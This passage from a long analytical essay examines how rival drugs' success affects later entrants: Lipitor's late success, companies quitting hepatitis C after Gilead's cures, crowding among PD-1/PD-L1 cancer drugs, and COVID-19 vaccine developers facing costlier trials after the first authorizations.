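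Quality can make up for launching late, though apparently not for a very long delay. Ulrik Schulze and Michael Ringel of the Boston Consulting Group examined 53 drugs in 15 classes. According to Reuters Events' *Which Is More Important for Commercial Success*, a later drug with strong medical advantages earned 38% of its achievable value if it launched two to five years after the first, and about 17% if it launched later than that. The same account puts an average drug that launches first at 8% below the best case in one place and at only 40% of the best case in another, so it doesn't establish how much quality is worth compared with launch order. Schulze and Ringel write in their own short summary, *What Matters Most in Biopharma Commercial Success?*, that being best used to be as good as being first but had become less so.

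Cha and Yu also find that being first became more valuable. The advantage rose from five points for launches before 2000 to ten points afterwards. *The Shrinking Value Of Best-In-Class And First-In-Class Drugs*, in the trade publication In Vivo, predicts that being first will become less valuable, because insurers trying to control spending will be less willing to let one expensive drug dominate. A follower that offers insurers a low price could then win a large share of the market, but prices in that market would be lower.

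### A late drug that became the best-selling one

Atorvastatin, sold as Lipitor, is the usual example of a late drug that outsold earlier ones. It is a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol by blocking an enzyme the body needs to make it. Bruce Roth, a chemist at the American company Warner-Lambert, first made the compound in 1985, when Merck's Mevacor was already in its final trials. Mevacor went on sale in 1987, and three more statins, one of them also from Merck, followed before Lipitor's launch in early 1997.

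Atorvastatin worked no better than Mevacor in animals. Simons (2003), in *The $10 Billion Pill*, reports that colleagues told Roth in the late 1980s that it was too late for another cholesterol drug, and that Warner-Lambert nearly ended the project. *Against odds, Lipitor became world's top seller* (6abc, 2011) reports that the company's marketing executives expected sales of at most $300 million a year. Roth asked for one human trial, and management agreed on the understanding that the company would give up on statins if the trial failed.

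The trial had 24 volunteers, all Warner-Lambert employees. The lowest dose cut "bad" (LDL) cholesterol by 38%, more than rival drugs achieved at their highest recommended doses. The option to stop halfway was at its most valuable here, because for a small payment Warner-Lambert could learn whether its own molecule worked better than its rivals' drugs. The rivals' successes had shown only that statins worked.

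The company still had to pay for large trials and persuade doctors who were content with what they had. Leafstedt, Marta and colleagues (1999), in *Lipitor*, a business school case study, describe how it did both:

- It tested the drug in people with a rare inherited form of very high cholesterol that the other statins didn't adequately treat. This earned a fast review, and the FDA approved Lipitor six months after the application.
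- It ran direct comparisons with the leading statins, which companies seldom risk, and Lipitor lowered cholesterol more than any of them.
- It brought in Pfizer, which had no statin of its own. Pfizer paid $205 million in upfront and milestone payments, and half of the later costs, for a share of the sales.

Pfizer and Warner-Lambert also charged less for Lipitor than Merck did for Zocor, then the leading statin. Lipitor had almost 18% of the statin market by June 1998 and 42% in 2002. Its annual sales peaked at $12.9 billion, according to an NEJM blog.

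Merck had enlarged the market for Warner-Lambert's drug. In 1994 it reported that Zocor had cut deaths from heart attacks by 42% in a trial of 4,444 heart patients, which gave doctors a reason to prescribe statins in general. As many as 50 million Americans had high cholesterol in the late 1990s, but only 6 to 8 million were being treated. Warner-Lambert could therefore win untreated patients, and because people take statins for years, it could also switch patients from other companies' drugs. When a rival's success expands the market this much, the share left for a later drug can be worth more than the whole market seemed to be worth before.

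### The drugs nobody sees

Lipitor is famous because it succeeded, and the larger studies also select for success. They include only later drugs whose makers persisted. Régnier and Ridley's 50 drugs had all won approval. Cha and Yu also required sales above $100 million a year, which excludes drugs that reached the market but sold badly.

The prize in the continuation rule is what a company earns if its drug works, so it can be estimated without the drugs that failed in trials. But leaving out drugs that companies dropped because they expected to earn little biases the estimate.

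Suppose ten companies are each testing a drug after a rival's has been approved. Four expect to earn $500 million a year if their drugs work, and six expect $100 million. Finishing the trials is worthwhile only if a company expects more than $200 million a year, so the four stay and the six quit. If the forecasts are right, the four earn an average of $500 million. A researcher who uses that average to estimate what the six gave up will overstate it by a factor of five. The average over all ten companies, $260 million, is also too high, at 2.6 times what each of the six would have earned.

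Régnier and Ridley's sample is also biased in the opposite direction. They deliberately left out drugs that were much better than their predecessors, so Lipitor isn't among the 50. Their numbers are a reasonable guide for an ordinary late drug but are probably too low for an exceptional one.

The example also assumes that companies know which group they belong to. Warner-Lambert didn't, and it would have quit over a forecast of $300 million a year for a drug that eventually earned more than $125 billion in total. Other companies may have abandoned drugs that were just as good, but there can't have been many. The survivors' average overstates what most companies that quit gave up, and it is little help in estimating the losses of the few that were badly wrong to quit.

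### When each patient buys only once

All of these studies measure a later drug's share of a market that still exists when the drug arrives, but a cure can remove the market. The investment firm a16z writes that treatments given once, such as gene therapies, could become "last-in-class" drugs, which leave later companies with no patients to treat.

Hepatitis C came close to this. The virus infects the liver and over decades can cause scarring and cancer. Until 2011 doctors treated it mainly with months of interferon injections, which had harsh side effects and failed in many patients. In December 2013 the FDA approved Gilead's sofosbuvir (Sovaldi), a pill that blocks the enzyme the virus uses to copy itself. Patients took it with other drugs, usually for twelve weeks, and most were cured. In October 2014 Gilead combined it with a second drug in a single daily tablet, Harvoni, which cured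 well over 90% of patients with the strain most common in the United States.

Gilead's sales of hepatitis C drugs rose and fell within five years.

| Year | Gilead's hepatitis C sales | New competition and new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $12.4 billion | Harvoni in October, AbbVie's Viekira Pak in December |
| 2015 | $19.1 billion | |
| 2016 | $14.8 billion | Merck's Zepatier in January, Gilead's Epclusa in June |
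| 2017 | $9.1 billion | Gilead's Vosevi in July, AbbVie's Mavyret in August |
| 2018 | $3.7 billion | |

Suppose 1,000 people have a disease, nobody else catches it, and the leading company treats 250 of them a year. A competitor arrives three years later and wins a third of the market. If patients take the drug for life, the competitor has 333 customers who pay every year. If the drug is a cure, the leader has already cured 750 patients, and the competitor gets about 83 of the remaining 250, who each pay once. The hepatitis C market doesn't shrink this steadily, since people keep catching the virus and many don't know they have it, but patients who were already diagnosed and insured tended to be treated first.

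Prices also fell. Harvoni's list price was $94,500 for twelve weeks. When AbbVie's first combination arrived, Express Scripts, which manages drug coverage for American employers and insurers, made it the preferred treatment in return for a discount, and Gilead soon expected its own discounts to average 46% in 2015. AbbVie then launched Mavyret in 2017 at $26,400 for eight weeks, about half of Harvoni's price after a 46% discount. If Gilead's average price also halved between 2015 and 2018, the number of patients it treated must have fallen by about 60% to produce the drop in sales.

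### Who left, and why

Some companies dropped planned treatments early. In June 2014, six months after Sovaldi's approval, the German company Boehringer Ingelheim withdrew its applications for faldaprevir, saying that newer treatments meant the drug no longer addressed an unmet need. That October, Bristol-Myers Squibb stopped seeking American approval for a two-drug combination, citing the rapid change in treatment. In 2015 it won approval for one of the two drugs, daclatasvir, for use with Gilead's sofosbuvir (Sovaldi).

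In 2014 Merck also bought Idenix for about $3.85 billion, and Johnson & Johnson bought Alios for about $1.75 billion. Each acquisition included an experimental drug that blocked the same viral enzyme as sofosbuvir, in much the same way. Sofosbuvir's success probably attracted both buyers, because it had shown that such drugs could work and that insurers would pay high prices for them. By 2017 both companies had abandoned the drugs they bought.

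Johnson & Johnson announced on 11 September 2017 that it was ending development of its three-drug hepatitis C combination, then in Phase II, citing the growing number of highly effective treatments already available. Its earlier pill, Olysio, had sold about $2.3 billion in 2014, largely because doctors prescribed it with Gilead's Sovaldi. Olysio lost most of those sales the next year, after Gilead had combined two of its own drugs in one tablet.

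Merck dropped its two combinations on 29 September 2017, citing its own data and the competition. Months earlier it had taken a $2.9 billion charge against uprifosbuvir, the Idenix drug in both combinations, citing changes in the drug's profile and lower expectations for prices and the market.

Both companies quit within two months of Mavyret's approval, but Merck had recorded its charge in its 2016 accounts, so Merck had lost confidence well before Mavyret reached the market.

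Weak data can't explain Johnson & Johnson's exit. Trials already under way continued, and the combination cured nearly everyone who took it for six or eight weeks. But rival drugs already cured more than nine patients in ten, so a new one could offer little improvement except a shorter treatment or a lower price. Weak results played a larger part in Merck's decision, but as with Agios's sickle-cell drug, they looked weak partly because the competition was so good. Merck also still had Zepatier to sell, so it was giving up only its next generation of hepatitis C drugs.

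Prices fell largely because several companies had succeeded, so falling prices aren't really a separate explanation either. The same successes shrank the pool of patients. Insurers' resistance to paying $1,000 a pill might have brought prices down anyway, but insurers would have had much less bargaining power without AbbVie's drugs. Most of the pressure on Johnson & Johnson therefore counts as a discouragement effect. For Merck, outsiders can't separate the effect of its rivals' success from that of its own drug's shortcomings.

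By 2017, neither company could learn much from rivals' successes. These combinations were already known to cure hepatitis C, so another approval could only reduce what a later drug could earn. Johnson & Johnson said it would concentrate instead on hepatitis B, which existing drugs could control but rarely cure.

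## PD-1 and PD-L1 cancer drugs after the first approvals

In 2017, Johnson & Johnson and Merck gave up on their new hepatitis C combinations. That same year, companies and hospitals around the world started 774 trials of PD-1 and PD-L1 cancer drugs, a class that already had five products on the market. The number of trials kept rising, and by 2025 regulators had approved more than thirty of these drugs.

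### How one target came to serve many cancers

PD-1 and PD-L1 drugs block a brake on the immune system. T cells, the immune cells that kill infected or abnormal cells, carry a receptor called PD-1. Many tumor cells carry a protein called PD-L1, and when the two bind, the T cell switches off. PD-L1 also protects healthy tissue from attack in this way. An antibody that attaches to either protein keeps them apart, so the T cell can keep killing tumor cells. Because the brake is part of the immune system and not a mutation found in one kind of tumor, the same antibody can work against cancers of the skin, lung, kidney and liver.

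How well PD-1 and PD-L1 drugs work varies considerably by type of cancer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming resistance to anti-PD-1/PD-L1 therapy in cancer*, gathered 118 trials in which 22,433 patients received one of these drugs alone. When the drug was the first treatment for advanced cancer, tumors shrank substantially in about half of patients with Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare skin cancer, but in only about 15% of those with stomach or liver cancer. Success in melanoma therefore made success in another cancer more likely but not certain. In the continuation rule, that success raises a company's confidence, and each new cancer brings its own prize.

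The FDA approved Merck's Keytruda (pembrolizumab) in September 2014 and Bristol-Myers Squibb's Opdivo (nivolumab) that December, both for melanoma. Roche's Tecentriq followed in 2016, AstraZeneca's Imfinzi and Pfizer and Merck KGaA's Bavencio in 2017, and Regeneron and Sanofi's Libtayo in 2018. Bavencio was first approved for Merkel cell carcinoma and Libtayo for another skin cancer. Neither cancer had an approved PD-1 or PD-L1 drug at the time, and about half of patients with these cancers respond to such drugs.

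China began approving domestic drugs at the end of 2018 with toripalimab and sintilimab, followed by camrelizumab in 2019. Li and colleagues count 32 drugs approved worldwide by April 2025, including newer antibodies that also act on a second target. China was the first to approve 19 of the 32, and the United States was the first to approve ten.

### Counting the response

The Cancer Research Institute, an American nonprofit, and the research company IQVIA have repeatedly published surveys of PD-1 and PD-L1 drug trials in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. *Combinations take centre stage in PD1/PDL1 inhibitor clinical trials* (Upadhaya, Neftelinov and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of trials started each year.

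| Year | All new trials | Antibody alone | Antibody with another treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 110 | 41 | 69 |
| 2015 | 279 | 74 | 205 |
| 2016 | 496 | 141 | 355 |
| 2017 | 774 | 197 | 577 |
| 2018 | 871 | 184 | 687 |
| 2019 | 923 | 135 | 788 |
| 2020 (nine months) | 842 | 91 | 751 |

The number of trials testing a PD-1 or PD-L1 antibody alone peaked in 2017, roughly as one would expect as the easier questions were answered. The number testing an antibody in combination with other treatments kept growing.

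| Trials counted in | Launched so far | Still active |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | not given | 1,506 |
| September 2019 | 3,362 | 2,975 |
| September 2020 | 4,400 | 3,674 |
| Survey published February 2022 | 5,683 | 4,897 |

The surveys overstate how fast the number of PD-1 and PD-L1 trials grew. Upadhaya and colleagues report that growth doubled in 2020, and the Cancer Research Institute's *Cancer Immunotherapy Clinical Trials Continue to Grow Globally* reports a 278% rise in trials since 2017. Both appear to compare all trials ever launched with only the active trials in earlier years. If only active trials are counted in every year, the rise since 2017 was 225%, and the increase in the year to September 2020 was about 700, similar to each of the two previous years. Li and colleagues found 7,381 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov by April 2025, but that is a different database, so the figures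 may not be comparable.

The trials also became much smaller. Yu, Hodge and colleagues (2020) report in *Trends in clinical development for PD-1/PD-L1 inhibitors* that average planned enrollment fell from 429 patients for trials started in 2014 to 129 for those started in 2019. Multiplying by the number of new trials gives about 47,000 planned patients in 2014 and 119,000 in 2019, so the number of new trials grew eightfold while their total planned enrollment grew two and a half times. Even so, the trials active in September 2019 together needed more than 500,000 patients.

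Doctors, small biotech companies and the market leaders, rather than rivals, ran many of these trials to test Keytruda or Opdivo in new cancers or in new combinations. The review *PD-1 and PD-L1* reports that 29% of active trials in the 2022 survey, or about 1,400, tested antibodies that the FDA hadn't approved, which is a better sign that competitors persisted. Trials of unapproved antibodies were the fastest-growing group in the 2020 survey.

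### Why companies kept entering

Companies developing PD-1 drugs could reach new patients by testing the drugs in more cancers, whereas hepatitis C drugs competed for a single group of patients that shrank as the leading drugs cured them. Keytruda alone now has 40 approved uses in 20 cancers, and each use began as a separate trial that a competitor could, in principle, have run first. But companies also crowded into the largest market, the most common type of lung cancer, for which Li and colleagues list sixteen approved drugs.

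A late company could also compete by combining its antibody with another of its drugs. Most patients don't respond to the antibody alone, so a company whose combination improved the response might sell both drugs. Novartis, for example, tested its PD-1 antibody, spartalizumab, with melanoma drugs it already sold. OncLive's *A New Generation of Drugs Targeting PD1/PDL1 Takes Shape in Oncology* describes this as a way to stand out in a crowded field.

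National borders mattered at least as much, because a Chinese company that entered the class late could still be early in its own market. In 2020 most Chinese cancer patients weren't receiving any PD-1 or PD-L1 drug, according to Yu and colleagues, although China had more than four million new cancer cases a year. Chinese companies could run trials quickly because so many patients were not receiving these drugs. In trials of one of these antibodies alone, the median site recruited 0.22 patients a month in the United States and 1.5 in China. At those rates, thirty sites would need about twenty months to fill a 129-patient trial in the United States and three months in China. The first three Chinese drugs took only 26 to 45 months to develop.

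Patents might have closed the American market to rival drugs. Bristol-Myers Squibb and its Japanese partner Ono sued Merck over a patent on using PD-1 antibodies to treat melanoma (Big Molecule Watch, *BMS settles Keytruda patent suit against Merck*, 2017). Bristol-Myers Squibb's Opdivo was well ahead of Merck's Keytruda, with sales of $920 million against $356 million in the third quarter of 2016, according to BioPharma Dive. But in January 2017 Merck agreed to pay $625 million and a royalty on Keytruda's worldwide sales, 6.5% through 2023 and 2.5% from 2024 through 2026, in return for a license and an end to the litigation (Merck, 2017).

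A royalty of this size hardly affects the decision to continue. In the earlier example, the company with a remaining prize of 30 would keep about 28 after paying 6.5%, but nothing if a court ordered it to stop selling. The settlement also gave Bristol-Myers Squibb and Ono income from their rival's success. City News Service's *Akeso's Lung Cancer Drug Beats Keytruda in Phase III Trial* puts Keytruda's 2025 sales at $31.6 billion. A 2.5% royalty on those sales is about $790 million, of which Bristol-Myers Squibb gets three-quarters.

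### What the later drugs earned

Opdivo lost its lead to Keytruda. Merck and Bristol-Myers Squibb each wanted their drug to be the first treatment given for advanced lung cancer. Merck restricted Keytruda's main trial to patients whose tumors had high levels of PD-L1, and the trial succeeded in 2016. Bristol-Myers Squibb tested Opdivo in a broader group, and its trial failed that summer. In 2024, Keytruda sold about $29.5 billion, Opdivo $9.3 billion, Imfinzi $4.7 billion, Tecentriq roughly $4 billion and Libtayo $1.2 billion. The second drug sold about two-thirds less than the first, a steeper drop than the 40% that Berndt and colleagues found among ulcer drugs.

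Libtayo's sales of $1.2 billion a year were only 4% of Keytruda's, but that is more than most successful drugs earn. A company that correctly predicted in 2015 that the sixth drug of this kind would win only a tiny share could still have been right to continue developing it, if it also foresaw how large the market would become. The later drugs that reached the market varied a good deal in earnings. Clarivate, which publishes drug market forecasts, expected in the early years that sales of Merck KGaA's Bavencio would reach $1 billion a year in 2021, but they were still below that in 2024.

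### Those that fell short

Novartis's trial of spartalizumab in melanoma missed its goal in 2020. The company then paid the Chinese firm BeiGene $650 million for rights to another PD-1 antibody, tislelizumab, in North America, Europe and Japan, and returned them in September 2023 without having sold the drug in the United States. BeiGene, since renamed BeOne Medicines, won American approval itself six months later. A study that tracks companies would therefore count Novartis as leaving the class, even though the drug was only delayed.

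Eli Lilly failed to win FDA approval for sintilimab, which it was developing with the Chinese company Innovent. The application relied on a single lung cancer trial run entirely in China. In February 2022 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 to ask for another trial, and Eli Lilly's *Lilly Announces Complete Response Letter for Sintilimab* (2022) reported the rejection the next month.

CancerNetwork's *FDA's ODAC Cites Need for Additional Research for Sintilimab Combo* quotes an FDA reviewer's objections to the trial, although the agency acknowledged the reported safety and efficacy. The patients didn't reflect the diversity of Americans with lung cancer, and the company hadn't consulted the agency until the trial was over. The reviewer added that the trial couldn't have been run in the United States. Its comparison group received chemotherapy without a PD-1 drug, and American doctors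 by then routinely gave Keytruda with chemotherapy, so Merck's success had raised Lilly's remaining cost, much as Roche's success in SMA had raised Novartis's. The Cancer Letter's *In a 14:1 vote, ODAC nixes a PD-1 drug developed in China* (2022) reports that the agency had cited 25 drugs, many of them also developed only in China, so the decision was a warning to other companies too.

Some of the combinations failed. A molecule that blocks both PD-L1 and TGF-β, another signal that restrains the immune system, entered trials in 2015. Several later studies stopped after missing their main goals, and Li and colleagues report that no regulator has approved a drug of that type.

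### A new design against the leader

The challenge to Keytruda that has worried investors most comes from ivonescimab, a single antibody from the Chinese company Akeso that blocks both PD-1 and VEGF, the blood-vessel growth signal that Avastin blocks. The combination was already known to work, because the FDA had approved a lung cancer regimen of Tecentriq, Avastin and chemotherapy, and two kidney cancer regimens that paired a PD-1 or PD-L1 antibody with a drug acting on the VEGF receptor. In December 2022 the American company Summit Therapeutics agreed to pay $500 million upfront for rights to ivonescimab in the United States, Canada, Europe and Japan.

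In 2024 Akeso and Summit announced that ivonescimab had beaten Keytruda in a trial of 398 Chinese lung cancer patients. Median progression-free survival, the time before the cancer worsened or the patient died, was 11.1 months with ivonescimab and 5.8 with Keytruda. Few late entrants test their drug directly against the leader, because a loss would be hard to explain to doctors. NDTV Profit's *US FDA Rejects Summit's China-Originated Lung Cancer Drug* reports that the result set off a series of licensing deals for similar drugs from China. By late 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s Summit rejection puts PD-1xVEGF class on notice to establish overall survival*, Bristol-Myers Squibb and BioNTech had one in Phase III. Pfizer and AbbVie had others at earlier stages, as did Merck, which was seeking a replacement for its own Keytruda.

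On 15 November 2026 Summit disclosed that the FDA had rejected its first American application, which was for ivonescimab in previously treated lung cancers with a mutation in the EGFR gene. The drug had delayed progression, but its effect on survival was not statistically significant, with a median of 16.8 months against 14 for chemotherapy alone, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s ivonescimab optimism meets FDA scrutiny*. The trial had started in China and added Western patients later, and 257 of the 275 events behind the progression result occurred in patients enrolled in China. The FDA had raised the problem with Summit twice before the company applied, whereas it raised it with Lilly only after Lilly had applied.

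Two weeks later Summit reported a better result from HARMONi-3, a global trial in 603 patients with untreated squamous lung cancer. Median progression-free survival was 10.4 months with ivonescimab plus chemotherapy and 6.4 months with Keytruda plus chemotherapy. Summit's chief medical officer said close to 60% of participants came from North America and Europe, according to MarketBeat's *Summit Therapeutics Lung Cancer Drug Tops Pembrolizumab in Late-Stage Trial*. Summit Therapeutics' *Ivonescimab Plus Chemo Demonstrates Statistically Significant & Clinically Meaningful PFS Improvement* describes the survival data only as a favorable trend, and serious drug-related side effects were more common with ivonescimab (30.6% against 23.1%). A separate trial in China had already shown longer survival with ivonescimab than with tislelizumab, both given with chemotherapy. Fierce Biotech's *ASCO* gives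 the medians as 27.9 and 23.7 months.

Within two weeks, the rejection raised the remaining costs of the companies trailing Summit, and HARMONi-3 made it more likely that their drugs would beat Keytruda outside China. Their costs rose because a trial that has to show longer survival must follow patients for longer. How they will respond isn't yet known, but those with a drug in early trials have the option Warner-Lambert had with Lipitor of paying for one more trial before committing to the expensive ones.

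### Whether the crowding was wasteful

In *The Wild West of Checkpoint Inhibitor Development*, two senior FDA officials, Beaver and Pazdur (2021), criticized much of the development of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that release brakes on the immune system such as PD-1. Beaver said in OncologyLive's *Taming the Wild West* that the agency would no longer grant these drugs early approval based on low response rates in trials without a comparison group. She wanted companies to run multinational trials and share comparison groups. She and Pazdur also preferred that companies with new kinds of drug work with the makers of approved antibodies instead of developing copies. But Citeline's *Rx For Immuno-Oncology Excess?* notes that the FDA can't impose such changes by itself.

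The strongest evidence for their view is the shortage of patients. Recruitment to combination trials slowed by 70% in four years, according to the Cancer Research Institute's *New Report Charts Dramatic Growth in the Global Clinical Trial Landscape*. If two companies test nearly identical antibodies in the same cancer, the second trial takes patients from trials of something new, and all the trials slow down. The complaint is made in China as well as the United States. *A multicenter, real‐world study on effectiveness and safety* counts more than 150 companies running PD-1 or PD-L1 trials in China and calls the available drugs largely interchangeable.

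Insurers also need interchangeable drugs to bargain over price. Lilly made this argument for sintilimab, according to Citeline's *Lilly/Innovent Experience Show Hurdles Remaining For Chinese PD-1 Inhibitors*, but the rejection meant that nobody could test it in the United States. It was tested in China, where Innovent cut sintilimab's price by about 64% to get it onto the national insurance list in 2019, and domestic competitors made deep cuts to join the list a year later. Chinese patients gained from having several similar drugs, as Americans with hepatitis C did once AbbVie gave Express Scripts an alternative to Gilead's drugs.

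A dozen antibodies would probably have been enough to bring prices down, so the price cuts can't justify having 150 companies in the field. Repeating a trial in another country isn't always wasteful, because the FDA was willing to infer little from Chinese patients. The duplication may also have had an unplanned benefit if it gave Akeso experience that helped it develop ivonescimab. The company had earlier helped develop penpulimab, an ordinary PD-1 antibody of the kind officials were complaining about.

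## COVID-19 vaccine developers after the first authorizations

Unlike developers of PD-1 drugs, who could move on to cancers that the leaders hadn't reached, COVID-19 vaccine developers had a single disease to prevent. The FDA gave emergency authorization to Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine on December 11, 2020, and to Moderna's on December 18. Each had prevented about 95% of cases in its main trial. Both contain mRNA, genetic instructions that make a person's cells produce a protein from the virus, so that the immune system learns to recognize the virus. They were the first RNA vaccines in clinical use, according to *Trends in COVID-19 Vaccine Development* (Okuyama, 2024).

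On 10 December 2020, 52 candidate vaccines were in human trials, according to a World Health Organization (WHO) count reported in CGTN's *A closer look at COVID-19 candidate vaccines around the world* (2020). The number grew after the first authorizations, to 137 in January 2022 according to Gavi's *The COVID-19 vaccine race* (2022). Okuyama found 183 vaccines and candidates on the WHO's list in March 2023. The table compares that list with WHO figures for late December 2020, reproduced in Independent Pharmacist. Its total for March 2023 is 182 because Okuyama dropped two entries and counted one twice.

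| Technology | In trials, 29 December 2020 | In trials or use, 30 March 2023 | Of those, in late trials or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein or protein fragment | 19 | 59 | 28 |
| Viral vector (a harmless virus carries the gene) | 17 | 32 | 13 |
| Inactivated or weakened virus | 10 | 24 | 16 |
| DNA | 8 | 17 | 4 |
| RNA | 7 | 43 | 15 |
| Virus-like particle | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 63 | 182 | 79 |

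The number of RNA candidates grew sixfold while the total roughly tripled, as one would expect if Pfizer's and Moderna's success persuaded others that RNA vaccines work. But the list includes some updated versions of the leaders' own vaccines as separate candidates, and many of the newcomers must already have been in preclinical work in December 2020. RNA vaccines are also quick to design, which could explain some of the growth.

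Each count covers a single date, so we can't tell from them how many of the original 52 survived. More than half of the 2023 entries were still in early trials, and many of those were probably "zombies" in Krieger's sense. Gavi counted 21 vaccines in use by January 2022. If all 21 had been among the 63, a third of that group would have reached the public in about a year. A third is also the usual success rate for infectious disease vaccines that enter human trials, according to *From Bench to the Clinic*, a review of mRNA vaccine technology. However, governments were accepting less evidence than usual, so the comparison overstates how well the later developers did.

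### Why developers stopped

Merck was the first of the big vaccine companies to give up. On 25 January 2021 it ended both of its candidates after Phase I because, according to Merck (2021), the immune responses were "inferior to those seen following natural infection" and to those reported for other vaccines. A vaccine that produces a weaker immune response than infection does would have had poor prospects even without competitors, so Merck probably stopped mainly because of its own data. The company moved its research and production capacity to two COVID-19 treatments. IAVI (2021), the nonprofit developing one of the candidates with Merck, planned to continue research on the underlying technology.

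Other developers were reacting to a standard their rivals had set. *SARS-CoV-2*, a 2022 review of 40 candidates, reports that the American company Altimmune dropped a nasal-spray vaccine in June 2021 because it produced fewer antibodies than the authorized vaccines. Altimmune might have continued with the same results a year earlier, when nobody knew how many antibodies a good vaccine would produce.

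The leaders' success encouraged CureVac, a German company, most directly, because its vaccine also used mRNA. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) began reviewing the vaccine in February 2021. That June a large trial put its efficacy at 47%, and the final figure was 48% (Meyer 2021, *CureVac scraps its first-generation COVID-19 vaccine candidate, shares tumble*), below the WHO's minimum of 50%. In terms of the continuation rule, rivals had shown that the approach worked, but CureVac's own product still failed. According to Clinical Trials Arena, it used mRNA without the chemical modification in Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines, and its dose was 12 micrograms, compared with 30 for Pfizer's and 100 for Moderna's.

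CureVac withdrew its application on 11 October 2021, four months after the poor efficacy result that had made approval doubtful. The company said that approval could come no earlier than the second quarter of 2022, by which time it expected its improved vaccine, developed with GSK, to be in late-stage trials. It didn't mention the efficacy result in explaining the decision.

The University of Queensland and the Australian company CSL stopped developing their vaccine because it caused false positives on HIV tests. The vaccine contained a fragment of an HIV protein to hold it in shape, and some of the 216 volunteers in Phase I developed antibodies that the tests detected, although nobody was infected. CSL's *Update on The University of Queensland COVID-19 vaccine* (2020) announced the decision on 11 December 2020, the day the FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine. The university's Paul Young said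 the team could re-engineer the vaccine, but this would take "another 12 or so months". The Australian government cancelled its order for 51 million doses, and CSL agreed to make 20 million more doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine, in addition to the 30 million already under way.

The flaw would have been serious in any year, but a twelve-month delay was much easier to reject when other vaccines were about to become available, so even this exit was partly due to rivals. CEPI, an international body that funds vaccines against epidemics, stopped funding this one but kept working with the university on the technology.

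Imperial College London's exit looks like the clearest case of discouragement. In January 2021 its team decided not to start a Phase III trial in Britain. Robin Shattock, who led the project, said it was "not the right time to start a new efficacy trial" while the country was vaccinating people with approved products (Scheuber, *Imperial vaccine tech to target COVID mutations and booster doses*). The results of the early trials were still pending, so bad final data can't have caused the decision. But those results later showed that even at the highest dose, only about three in five volunteers developed detectable antibodies after two injections, so the vaccine would probably have needed more work anyway.

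Sanofi stopped developing an mRNA COVID-19 vaccine on 28 September 2021 despite good early results. Between 91% and 100% of participants had developed neutralizing antibodies, which block the virus from infecting cells, according to BusinessLIVE's *French drug maker Sanofi reports positive vaccine results* (2021). Sanofi (2021) explained that "sufficient mRNA COVID-19 vaccines supply can be expected going forward." It continued developing a protein-based COVID-19 vaccine with GSK and moved its mRNA work to influenza and other diseases.

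Sanofi's stated reason is believable, but it may not be the only one. Its vaccine used unmodified mRNA, and Sanofi said the same day, when it announced its results, that it was speeding up its switch to modified mRNA. By then two rivals had succeeded with modified mRNA, and CureVac had failed with the unmodified kind. The share of volunteers who develop antibodies is also weak evidence that they develop enough of them.

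Some developers stopped because their own country no longer needed another vaccine. *SARS-CoV-2* reports that Kazakhstan decided against producing its second vaccine because it had enough doses of its first. Iran authorized a domestic vaccine, Fakhravac, in September 2021 and abandoned production the next month, when Iranians turned to imported vaccines.

### What it costs to test a second vaccine

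Collins (2021) writes in *Sanofi reports phase 1/2 mRNA results but withdraws from further COVID19 vaccines* that Sanofi would have needed about two more years of Phase III trials to measure its mRNA vaccine's efficacy. The first developers had measured efficacy in months by comparing the number of COVID-19 cases among volunteers who got a vaccine and those who got a placebo. Later developers had trouble doing the same once an effective vaccine was available.

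The ethical objection to placebo trials depends on who the volunteers are. Joseph Millum, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, discussed it at a January 2021 workshop (slides in Clinical Development & Operations SWAT Team, *Emerging Challenges to the Development of Covid-19 Vaccines*, 2021). If volunteers could get an authorized vaccine outside the trial, giving them a placebo exposes them to a risk. If they aren't yet eligible, and the country is distributing its scarce doses fairly, the trial doesn't deprive them of anything. A later developer could therefore still run a placebo trial among young, healthy people, or in countries with few doses.

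A trial in young people at low risk of exposure has to be larger or longer because fewer participants catch the disease, and it provides no evidence about the older people who most need protection. Volunteers also leave when their turn for vaccination comes. HIV i-Base, a British patient-information charity, argued that anyone offered a vaccine by the health service should be able to find out whether the trial had given them a placebo.

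The alternative is to compare the new vaccine with an authorized one. Dean Follmann, a statistician at the same institutes, calculated how large such trials would be relative to a placebo-controlled trial with 30,000 people and 150 cases of disease.

| Comparison group receives | What the new vaccine has to show | Cases needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placebo | That it prevents disease | 150 | 30,000 |
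| A vaccine with 70% efficacy | That it is better (if it is really 90% effective) | 42 | 27,000 |
| A vaccine with 80% efficacy | That it is better (if it is really 90% effective) | 92 | 72,000 |
| A vaccine with 90% efficacy | No more than twice as many cases, or at least 80% efficacy | 94 | about 103,000 |

The last trial is large because almost nobody in it gets sick. Suppose 1% of unvaccinated people would catch COVID-19 during the trial. If half the participants receive a placebo and half receive a vaccine with 90% efficacy, 1% of the placebo group and 0.1% of the vaccinated group get sick, or 0.55% overall. If both halves receive such a vaccine, only 0.1% get sick, so cases are 5.5 times rarer. The trial comparing two vaccines needs 94 cases, compared with 150 for the placebo trial, but finding them takes about 3.4 times as many participants.

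A developer can shrink a trial against an authorized vaccine by accepting a looser standard. If up to four times as many cases are allowed with the new vaccine as with the authorized one, about 28,500 people are enough, but a vaccine with only 60% efficacy could then pass. Researchers must also assume that the authorized vaccine still works as well as it did in its original trial, and new variants and fading immunity make that doubtful. The developer needs doses of its rival's vaccine too, while governments are short of them.

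If costs rise in proportion to the number of people, the remaining cost of 10 in the earlier continuation example becomes 34. The firm with the largest remaining prize in that example expected to earn 15, so it would quit even though its rival's success had made it more optimistic about its own product.

Low infection rates also hindered developers that still used placebos. CanSino, a Chinese company, was among the first to test a vaccine in people, but BioPharma Dive reports that the company struggled to complete a large Phase III trial after cases in China declined.

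### How immune-response trials made followers' work cheaper

A follower can avoid counting cases if regulators accept antibody levels as a substitute. It gives one group its own vaccine and another an authorized one, measures their antibodies a few weeks later, and tries to show that its own vaccine does about as well. Follmann estimated that this would take a few hundred volunteers. Researchers call the method immuno-bridging because it uses evidence that one vaccine protects people to infer that another does too.

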